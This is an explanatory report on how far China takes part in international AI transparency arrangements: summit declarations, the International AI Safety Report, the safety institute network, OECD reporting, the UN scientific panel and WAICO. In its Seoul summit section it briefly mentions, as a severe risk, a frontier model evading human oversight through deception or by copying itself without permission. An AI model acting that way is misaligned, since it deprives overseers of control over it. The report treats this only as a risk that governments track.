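# China's participation in and absence from multilateral AI transparency channels

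## What are AI transparency channels, and which ones exist?

An AI transparency channel is a standing arrangement through which governments, or experts they name, share information about what artificial intelligence can do, what risks it carries, how it performed in tests, or what went wrong with it. A yearly scientific report and a network of institutes that meets regularly both count, but a single phone call between two ministers does not. Governments have set up at least seven such arrangements since 2023. China founded one of them, belongs to some, and is absent from others.

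Most of the relevant information concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. Researchers run evaluations to find out what these models can do. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) describes evaluations as empirical tests of a system's behaviour and abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological misuse. For example, an evaluator might give a model a simulated company network and record how far it gets in breaking in. Better prompts, extra tools or more computing time can reveal abilities that a plain question would miss, so results depend heavily on the evaluator's effort to bring those abilities out, which specialists call elicitation.

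Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it. An outside tester needs special access and usually the developer's goodwill. The typical outside tester is an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI for risks. Several have changed their names. The British institute is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025.

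### Why rivals might want a channel

When a government cannot see what its rival is building, cautious planners tend to assume that the rival is further ahead than it looks, and less careful. In *The Demand for International Regimes*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1982) gave a general account of how institutions can reduce that kind of uncertainty, using cases from trade and money. He argued that governments pass up agreements that would benefit both sides because good information is hard to get and often missing. One side knows more than the other, and either may cheat or promise what it cannot deliver. He compared this to a used-car market in which few cars sell because buyers distrust the sellers, though many more would sell if everyone knew the facts. A standing institution with regular procedures supplies better information. It also links today's dealings to future ones, so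 governments gain less from deception. The parties need not like each other for this to work, so long as some agreement would leave both of them better off.

Other parts of the same article give reasons for doubt about China and the United States. Keohane expected potential partners to be more sceptical of "closed" governments, which shield their decision-making from outsiders, because partners want to know a government's intentions as well as its resources and formal positions. He also noted that when states share research, weak states have more reason to join than strong ones, although the scheme fails without the strong. By this reasoning, foreign governments would discount what China tells them, and the United States, whose companies lead in frontier AI, would see little benefit in sharing what it knows. Keohane meant to explain typical behaviour, not the decisions of particular governments,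 so his argument is only a reason to expect friction.

In September 2026, a week before President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping were due to meet in Washington, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), described both the suspicion between the two countries and the wish to reduce it. The United States had accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and China had accused the United States of trying to hold Chinese companies down and build a monopoly. Yet Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, told a security forum in Beijing that the need for cooperation on AI was growing. The American developers Anthropic and OpenAI, which both restrict access to their products in China, had also called for cooperation with China on safety.

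### Five kinds of information

What passes through a channel can be any of five things:

- Statements of intent, in which a government sets out what it plans or promises to do. A summit declaration is the usual example.
- Shared risk assessments, in which experts from several countries agree on what AI can do and how dangerous it is, mostly from published research.
- Test methods: which models to test, for what, with which software and tasks.
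- Test results: how a particular model actually performed.
- Incident notices, in which one government tells another that a serious event involving an AI system has occurred.

A statement of intent is the easiest of these for a government to give, because it chooses every word and need not reveal any secrets. For the same reason, the statement is of rather little value to recipients. Keohane observed that diplomats train to convey precisely what they wish. A risk assessment based on published papers is only slightly harder to provide, mainly because it takes experts' time and can be awkward to issue in the country's name if the government may not like the conclusions.

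For the remaining kinds, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) offers a useful ranking of what the British and American institutes should tell the other members of the institutes' international network. The ranking depends on whether an item contains a company's proprietary information and whether, if leaked, it could help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security. If the answer to both questions is clearly no, the institutes should share the item by default. If either answer is clearly yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might pass it to a trusted ally. They should decide everything else case by case.

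Some test methods are safer to share than others. Thurnherr saw little risk in sharing evaluation standards, or software such as Inspect, the British institute's testing platform. Complete sets of test tasks and elicitation techniques are riskier to share, because malicious users can use a technique that reveals a dangerous ability to reach that ability themselves. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian proposal for "maximum transparency" about an evaluation's purpose and method, which would still withhold test data on weapons and cyberattacks and insights into how to defeat a model's safeguards.

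Whether test results can be shared depends largely on timing. Thurnherr treated results that an institute shares after a model's release as a matter for judgement, and results shared before release as too sensitive for the network. Information about incidents also varies in sensitivity. Agreeing on what counts as an incident carries almost no risk, but a detailed report of a break-in at a leading AI company could reveal the company's weak spots to a thief. She allowed that a less detailed report might be shareable, and a bare notice would roughly fit that description.

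Results from an unreleased model are probably the riskiest item on the list for a state to reveal, followed closely by detailed incident reports. A competitor can learn from them how far the frontier has moved and where to look next. The institute can also lose its access by sharing them. Adan and colleagues warned that companies might be less willing to agree to voluntary testing if they knew that the results would be shared. Thurnherr was weighing disclosure to a network made up largely of American allies and partners, and all of these risks are greater between rivals.

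### The main channels

| Channel | Began | What it mainly carries | China's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 2023 | Statements of intent | Participant |
| International AI Safety Report | 2024 | Shared risk assessments | Experts contribute |
| US-China dialogue | 2024 | Statements of intent, views on risk | One of two parties |
| Institute network | 2024 | Test methods, joint tests | Outside |
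| OECD reporting (Hiroshima process) | 2025 | Companies' accounts of their risk practices | Absent |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 2025 | Shared risk assessments, statements of intent | Inside |
| WAICO | 2026 | Not yet settled | Founder and host |

The summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and that first meeting led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts from many countries. American and Chinese officials opened their own dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. The institute network began in November 2024 and has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. UK AISI lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

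China has a seat in the United Nations by right. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the General Assembly created two AI bodies by consensus on 26 August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They write a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, excluding military uses. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every member state, where the panel presents its report. Neither body has regulatory power. At most two panel members may be of the same nationality. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two nominees from China and two from the United States, and the General Assembly then appointed all four.

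The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is China's own project. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Its 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more countries acceded soon afterwards, while the organisation was still working out its leadership and governance. It is too early to know which of the five kinds of information, if any, members will exchange through WAICO.

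China participates in the channels open to all states, those to which a host invited it, and the one it founded. It is absent from the two where the United States and its partners set the terms of entry. Those two also carry the more technical material, about how institutes test models and how companies manage risk.

People on either side describe this split differently. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report, described a fragmented system, attributed this partly to export controls and a "zero-sum game mindset", and called for a framework centred on the United Nations. Most of its contributors were from Chinese institutions, and the programme that produced it was led jointly by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Adan and colleagues, writing before the institute network's first meeting,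 focused on what the network needed. They thought China's closeness to the frontier was a good reason to include it, but expected existing members to hesitate over a country they regarded as a rival. As a compromise, they proposed admitting particular Chinese researchers, university centres or technical organisations as associates or observers.

### The OECD reporting framework

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 members, mostly wealthy democracies. Its reporting framework fits the definition of a transparency channel somewhat loosely, since companies supply the information and governments are among the readers. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, drew up a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. It then asked the OECD for a way to monitor who was applying the code. According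 to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questionnaire follows the code's 11 actions and covers matters such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. Organisations describe how they handle these matters but do not use the framework to report actual incidents. The first version appeared in February 2025. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second, with simpler questions for smaller firms and separate questions for developers and users of models.

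By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from organisations in 11 countries, but none from China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had each reported twice.

The entry rules partly explain this. The OECD let an organisation report under the first version only if its home jurisdiction was an OECD member, belonged to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), or had adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* kept a jurisdiction test. China is not an OECD member, and the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* does not include it among the 46 countries that, with the European Union, make up GPAI.

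A candidate for GPAI membership must adhere to the OECD recommendation, show a proactive role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and be able to nominate experts. Existing members decide by consensus, so any member, including the United States, could block a Chinese application.

Adherence to the recommendation looks like the easier route. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is open to countries outside the organisation, and a Romanian organisation has reported twice although Romania is not an OECD member and has no national seat in GPAI. China is also familiar with the principles, since in June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed a set drawn from the same recommendation. But no Chinese organisation has reported by this route.

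The lack of Chinese reports is a real but modest loss for other governments. The OECD checks that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but it does not assess whether the answers are true. Even a full set of Chinese reports would therefore contain only companies' own accounts of their practices. Because every organisation answers the same questions, those reports would still make a Chinese developer's stated practices easier to compare with those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese readers have no comparable loss, because the OECD publishes all 60 reports in full and anyone in Beijing can read them.

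## What did China sign at the AI summits, and what did signing require?

Governments have agreed six main texts at the AI summits since 2023. China has signed three of them: the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration. None of the three requires any signatory to report anything. The texts China did not join cover testing models and sharing the results more fully, but they also describe plans rather than obligations.

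| Text | Date | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing | November 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

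At most eight countries signed all six documents: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Only ten countries and the European Union joined both the testing statement and the Seoul Declaration, and two of those ten, the United States and Britain, did not sign the later Paris statement.

### The dispute over inviting China

Before the Bletchley Park summit of 1 and 2 November 2023, members of Britain's governing Conservative Party disagreed for months about whether China should attend. In June, *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* (Devlin, 2023) reported that senior Conservative MPs wanted the prime minister to invite Beijing, amid calls for global "buy-in" on rules for AI.

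The government defended the invitation on safety grounds. In a written answer of 17 October (UK Parliament, *China*, 2023), the science department said that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations. It cited misuse leading to biological or cyber attacks as an example of a risk that crosses borders. Rishi Sunak repeated the argument nine days later, saying that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

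Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor, asked him to cancel China's invitation. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported her argument that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought that engaging with China only made Britain look weak. But Bob Seely, an MP who had pressed for a tougher China policy, called the invitation "broadly good news". He saw a risk that China would find out what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to exclude it before talks had begun.

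Truss questioned the worth of China's promises, while Seely worried about what China might learn. The organisers could address Seely's worry by controlling who sat in which room, and they planned a second day for "like-minded" countries. Truss's objection was never really tested, because the declaration China signed contained almost nothing that a government could break. In his closing remarks, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that those who had opposed the invitation, and those who had thought agreement with China impossible, "were wrong". He was right that China would come and sign, but getting it to sign a declaration that required so little was a limited success, and it left open whether China would act differently afterwards.

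### Who was in which room at Bletchley

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, led a delegation of academics, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). He spoke at the opening plenary. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that the delegation called for cooperation on safety and a greater say for developing countries in governing AI. On that first day, China, the United States, Britain, 25 other countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration.

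Accounts differ on whether China took part in the second day. Britain did not list China among the like-minded participants, and Wu did not appear in the official photograph. Yet The Japan Times (2023) reported that his ministry said the next day that he had attended a ministerial meeting. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes two outcomes from 2 November. All the countries present backed a shared scientific report on frontier AI, but only "a number of countries" agreed with companies on a plan for testing models. The accounts could both be accurate if Wu attended the first discussion but not the second.

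China is not a party to the testing plan. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the European Union and a group of American, British and French developers. The governments said they would plan to share the outcomes of evaluations, where it was safe, "with other countries where the frontier AI model will be deployed". This is the closest any Bletchley text comes to a promise about test results.

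Had China joined, it might have shared more results than it received. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access in China, so Beijing would have had little claim under the wording to results on their models. Chinese developers, however, release many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Other governments could have argued that such models were deployed in their countries and asked to see China's results.

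### What the Bletchley Declaration says about transparency

The word "transparency" occurs three times in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It first appears in a long list of issues that countries need to address, including fairness and privacy. Later, the countries "encourage all relevant actors" to offer "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to track and limit dangerous capabilities. The last mention is in a passage on national policies, which are to include "increased transparency by private actors developing frontier AI capabilities".

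These words leave nearly everything open:

- **Who discloses?** "Relevant actors", which in context mostly means companies. No sentence asks a government to disclose anything about models built in its territory.
- **What?** Plans for handling dangerous capabilities. A developer could publish such a plan without revealing a single test result or incident.
- **To whom?** The declaration names no recipient, whether another government, a secretariat or the public.
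- **By when?** It sets no date. The only date for future action is a hope of meeting again in 2024.

The qualifiers make the text even less demanding. "Context-appropriate" leaves each discloser to judge how much disclosure is enough, and under the passage on national policies, approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". China could publish nothing about a Chinese model without contradicting any sentence in the declaration, and the United States and Britain could do the same with their own models.

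Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, California's law SB 53 imposes a reporting duty specific enough for an official to establish that a company has missed a deadline. The law, which Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) quotes, requires a frontier developer to report any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. The law also defines what counts as a critical incident.

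Signing did create expectations. China publicly accepted, alongside the United States, that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that their developers bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety. Other governments can quote those words back to Chinese officials, and an official who disowned them would lose some credibility. Keohane thought repeated dealings discipline governments in roughly this way. The summit also produced one practical request, which was to nominate experts for the scientific report. Sunak said that every country had committed to do so.

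China can use the text in the same way. Signatories resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". DigiChina cited that line when describing how a network of state institutes later formed without China. Beijing can fairly ask how inclusive that was, but it cannot enforce the word "inclusive" any more than other governments can enforce "transparency".

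### Seoul: present, but not a signatory

South Korea and Britain ran the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three government texts that China did not join. On the first day, leaders met by video and adopted the Seoul Declaration (UK government, 2024) on behalf of the same ten countries and the European Union that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. The same group signed an accompanying statement of intent to build a network of safety institutes. China did not take part in this session (Landi, 2024, *Safety institutes to form 'international network' to boost AI research and tests*). According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the organisers had invited it only to the ministers' meeting.

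China did attend that meeting the next day. The participant list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and the technology company Tencent. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union then adopted a ministerial statement. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the main participants but not among the adopters. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reported that China attended the meetings but was "not part of the agreements".

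Of the texts China did not sign, this one is the most telling, because China was present and the signatories were not only US allies. They included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. In it, governments recognised a growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their own jurisdictions, where those models could pose severe risks. Their examples were a model that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. They planned to define the thresholds at which risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit. They also planned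 to share best practices and evaluation datasets, "as appropriate", through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions".

By signing, China would have publicly accepted that frontier models need external evaluation and that governments should exchange the materials for it. "External" here means outside the developer, but not necessarily outside the country. Signing would not have required China to hand over a dataset or give foreign testers access to a Chinese model. It is unclear why China did not sign, but there are two possible reasons. The statement gave safety institutes a "unique role" in cooperation, and China had no such institute at the time. Ministers were also building on a leaders' session from which the organisers had excluded China, which may have made the text less attractive to Beijing.

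### Paris and New Delhi: more signatures, fewer specifics

The positions reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China signed the final statement and the United States and Britain did not. China also sent a far more senior official than it had sent to Bletchley. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the delegation as President Xi Jinping's special envoy, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events. Chinese institutions used the summit to present the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

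China's signing of the statement without the United States and Britain does not show that China had become more open about AI and the other two less so. By not signing, the United States and Britain did not leave the institute network, and China did not gain access to it. Many Chinese attendees told Geopolitechs that the summit's tone had moved away from safety and towards development and innovation. US Vice President J.D. Vance criticised European-style technology regulation at the summit, which shocked some Chinese visitors who had assumed that Washington and Brussels were aligned. Geopolitechs also described a Chinese view that the United States had long tried to isolate China from AI governance, partly by drawing Europe to its side. Some Chinese experts worried that China might feel compelled to set its own standards in response.

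China, the United States and Britain all endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers when India published the text. Two days later, MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) put the total at 89, including the United States, Britain, China and the European Union. The total later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

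That is roughly three times as many signatories as at Bletchley. The declaration calls for secure and trustworthy AI, wider sharing of the technology's benefits and respect for national sovereignty. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as one to pool research capabilities. This may have made agreement easier, because a government that disliked the Seoul language on outside evaluation, or the regulatory tone that Vance attacked in Paris, could sign without changing anything it did.

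### What companies promised at Seoul

Companies made much more specific commitments than governments did. Seven developers, none of them Chinese, had published safety policies just before the Bletchley summit, where participants pressed others to do the same. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The only Chinese signatory was Zhipu AI, a large language model developer now called Z.ai. Tencent took part in the summit but did not sign.

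The commitments are voluntary, but each company undertook to publish, before the Paris summit, a safety framework focused on severe risks. Under the text archived in AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company should set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without countermeasures, explain how it chose them, and describe how it would keep its models below them. A company that could not keep a model below the thresholds should not develop or deploy it.

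Under the commitments, companies also promised public transparency about how they carry out these steps, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They should share more detailed material, as appropriate, with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", which the text defines as the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. Even with full compliance, the sensitive details about Zhipu's models would most naturally go to Beijing and those about OpenAI's to Washington. Each government would learn about the other's companies mainly from what those companies published.

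Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed shortly before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) noticed on 7 February that an updated British government web page listed them, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. Geopolitechs noted that the organisers had added the companies without a public announcement. Three of the 20 signatories were now Chinese.

None of the three Chinese signatories appears to have published the promised framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, shows 12 signatories with a published framework. The six without one are Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI from China, Mistral from France, Inflection from the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The remaining two signatories, IBM and Samsung, had published related documents.

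The evidence conflicts on whether Zhipu has published its framework. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded the framework as published, with implementation in progress. The institute's 2026 index, which used evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey response from Zhipu, lists a framework that "is not published". The newer finding agrees with METR's list and is more likely to be right.

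Publishing a commitment does not guarantee that a company will keep it. According to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached dangerous thresholds. Outsiders could see these changes because they could compare the old and new texts. The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly. A foreign government has no published baseline for Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, and would struggle to tell whether their practices had become stricter or looser since they signed.

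### The Chinese industry commitments

In December 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits, Chinese developers made safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found their wording distinctly similar to that of the Seoul commitments. In both, companies promise to be transparent about what frontier models can and cannot do, to build internal structures for keeping their systems secure, and to conduct red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

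Carnegie hoped this similarity would lead more Chinese firms to sign the Seoul commitments in Paris and help the industry converge on common practices. MiniMax and 01.AI signed, but DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two of China's best-known developers, had not by mid-2026. The similar wording suggests that the content of the Seoul commitments was not the main obstacle. A company willing to promise red-teaming and transparency at home might still see little benefit in making the same promise to foreign governments.

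How much foreign readers can learn from the domestic commitments depends on what the companies publish, which so far is limited. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and found that none had published a safety framework. For information sharing it gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D and DeepSeek a D-. Anthropic received a B+, but the American company xAI also received a D and Mistral a D-, so nationality explains only part of the difference. The institute found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than other developers about its models' tendency to act against their users' or developers' intentions.

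The institute attributed the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to China's regulatory environment, not to independent leadership on safety, and it criticised Chinese developers for deferring entirely to government guidance. For the companies, deference may simply be expected, because the authority they must satisfy is in Beijing and does not need a public document to question them.

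## What do Chinese experts contribute to shared scientific assessments?

The one practical request made at Bletchley was for governments to nominate experts to advise on a shared scientific report, and China did so. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has been China's nominee to the International AI Safety Report since the first edition. Two other Chinese scientists joined a separate United Nations panel in February 2026. These experts can influence how the reports describe AI and its risks. But both the report and the panel draw on existing research, so they are a poor way to learn about Chinese test results or incidents that are not already public. No such result or incident is known to have been disclosed through either.

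### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report, and its AI institute hosts the secretariat. His team published an interim report in May 2024, a full report in January 2025, two short updates later that year and a second full report in February 2026. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedure for the first report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a similar process with several rounds of review. Taken together, the two documents give these steps:

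1. The chair decides what the report will cover, and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
2. Each participating government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. The European Union, the OECD and the United Nations also have nominees.
3. The writers, a team of more than 30 for the 2026 report, produce drafts from existing research, and outside specialists comment on them.
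4. The advisory panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society comment on a combined draft.
5. The writers make the changes they think appropriate. Where panel members disagree, the chair and secretariat look for a consensus, and if they find none the chair decides.
6. The panel sees a near-final version. A member who still disagrees can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

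The chair decides the final wording. Zeng can argue for a change or record a dissent, but he cannot remove a sentence about China, just as the British nominee cannot remove one about Britain. The interim report has a page headed "Differing views". Neither full report has one, so if Zeng objected to anything in them, his objection does not appear in an appendix.

Beijing can nominate an expert to the panel without accepting any of the report's findings. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, the panel gave "technical feedback only", and the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

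### The Chinese contributors to each edition

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) listed four contributors from organisations in mainland China. Zeng was the Chinese government's nominee, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was a writer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed the same four, and the group has hardly changed since.

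| Edition | China's nominee | Senior advisers | Writer | US nominee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Zeng Yi | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Kwan Yee Ng | Saif Khan |
| First full report, January 2025 | Zeng Yi | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Kwan Yee Ng | Saif Khan |
| First update, October 2025 | Zeng Yi (on the July 2025 list) | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | None | Abby Warren (on the July 2025 list) |
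| Second full report, February 2026 | Zeng Yi | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Kwan Yee Ng | None |

Ng's absence from the October update probably means little, because the update had a smaller writing team (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) and Ng wrote for the next full report. The first two editions also had contributors from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Leila Khalatbari was a writer, and Pascale Fung was a senior adviser before moving to Meta. Neither appears in the October update or the 2026 report.

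The more important change is that no Chinese developer is listed as a reviewer of the 2026 report. One, Zhipu, reviewed the January 2025 report, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Those four American companies reviewed the 2026 report too, and OpenAI joined them. Because a company's reviewers know its models from the inside, they are better placed than even an eminent university professor to spot a mistaken description of those models or point to a document the writers missed.

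The United States, France and Türkiye nominated officials, whereas China, Brazil and India nominated academics. Zeng is familiar with official thinking, since he works at a state academy and jointly led the programme behind the World Internet Conference report that called for a UN-centred framework. He may know a good deal about Chinese policy, but it is unclear whether he has seen a ministry's or a company's unpublished tests, and his role on the panel does not require it.

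China has backed every edition, at least to the extent of nominating someone. The United States also did so at first. Khan came from the Commerce Department, and in July 2025, about six months into President Trump's second term, the UK government's panel list for the *International AI Safety Report* still included Warren, a lawyer in the same department. The 2026 report lists 29 countries with nominees, every country on the January 2025 list except the United States. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether the government disliked the contents or was pulling back from international agreements in general.

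By February 2026, the Chinese government was taking part but Chinese developers were not, while American developers were taking part but the US government was not. The American arrangement is probably more useful to a reader who wants technical detail about frontier models.

### Evidence about Chinese models

The procedure has no obvious way to include unpublished information. Under the British rules, the reports synthesise scientific literature and disclose their sources. Those sources need not be peer-reviewed, so they can include a developer's own technical paper. But a writer who learned privately how a Chinese model had performed in a test would have no source to cite.

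For example, in a late addition to the January 2025 report, Bengio cited DeepSeek's R1 model as a sign that researchers were reducing the cost of "inference scaling", which means giving a model more computing power to work on each problem. DeepSeek had released R1 that month, so anyone could examine it. The same note discussed o3, an OpenAI model not yet on the market, using early results that OpenAI had chosen to share. Bengio added that there was no public information about o3's real-world performance. Missing information can therefore limit assessments of American models as well as Chinese ones.

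Measurements of leading models have come largely from American sources. A chart in Bengio's note draws on OpenAI, Anthropic, the research group Epoch AI and several benchmark designers, but no Chinese organisation. Two charts in the October update use data from Epoch AI and the American company Scale AI. Chinese experts advised on this work, but their presence did not bring Chinese measurements into those charts. The lack of Chinese sources need not bias the numbers, because outsiders can test a Chinese open-weight model as easily as its developer can.

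The 2026 report counts 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. None of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments appears to have published one, so they probably added nothing to that evidence. Even with a sympathetic adviser in Beijing, the report cannot assess a framework that is not available to read.

Chinese contributors could still improve the reports by helping the writers with Chinese-language sources. Much Chinese policy and some Chinese research appears only in Chinese, and Ng, Zeng or the two Tsinghua advisers could direct the writers to it or correct a misreading. Such help would be almost invisible in the reports, which print dissents but not ordinary comments. It would be valuable to foreign readers because it would help them understand public material, although it would not make new material public.

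### The UN panel and its two Chinese members

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers AI's benefits as well as its dangers, but it works under a similar restriction. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) directs it to produce assessments by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The panel may not prescribe policy. It can add shorter thematic briefs to its annual report. In March 2026 the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, as co-chairs, so Bengio has led both of the main international assessments of AI.

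An open call in September and October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres said that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office had independently reviewed the candidates, the Inquirer reported. He then recommended 40 names to the General Assembly. Under the resolution, he had to look for expertise and a balance of regions and sexes, and give "due consideration" to nominations from governments. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

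NewPages' *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected* identifies the panel's Chinese members as Song Haitao, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and Wang Jian, a cloud computing specialist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Their terms run until February 2029. Neither was listed as a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, so China now has different experts in the two processes.

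The Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but when it appointed the members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China voted in favour, as did Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia, Newsday reported. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes", and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

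The complaint about selection has some merit, since an open call does not show why reviewers chose one applicant over another. The worry about authoritarian influence is harder to reconcile with the panel's design. China has two of the 40 members, the same number as the United States and Germany, and the panel cannot set rules for anyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* also notes that four members work mainly for large American technology companies.

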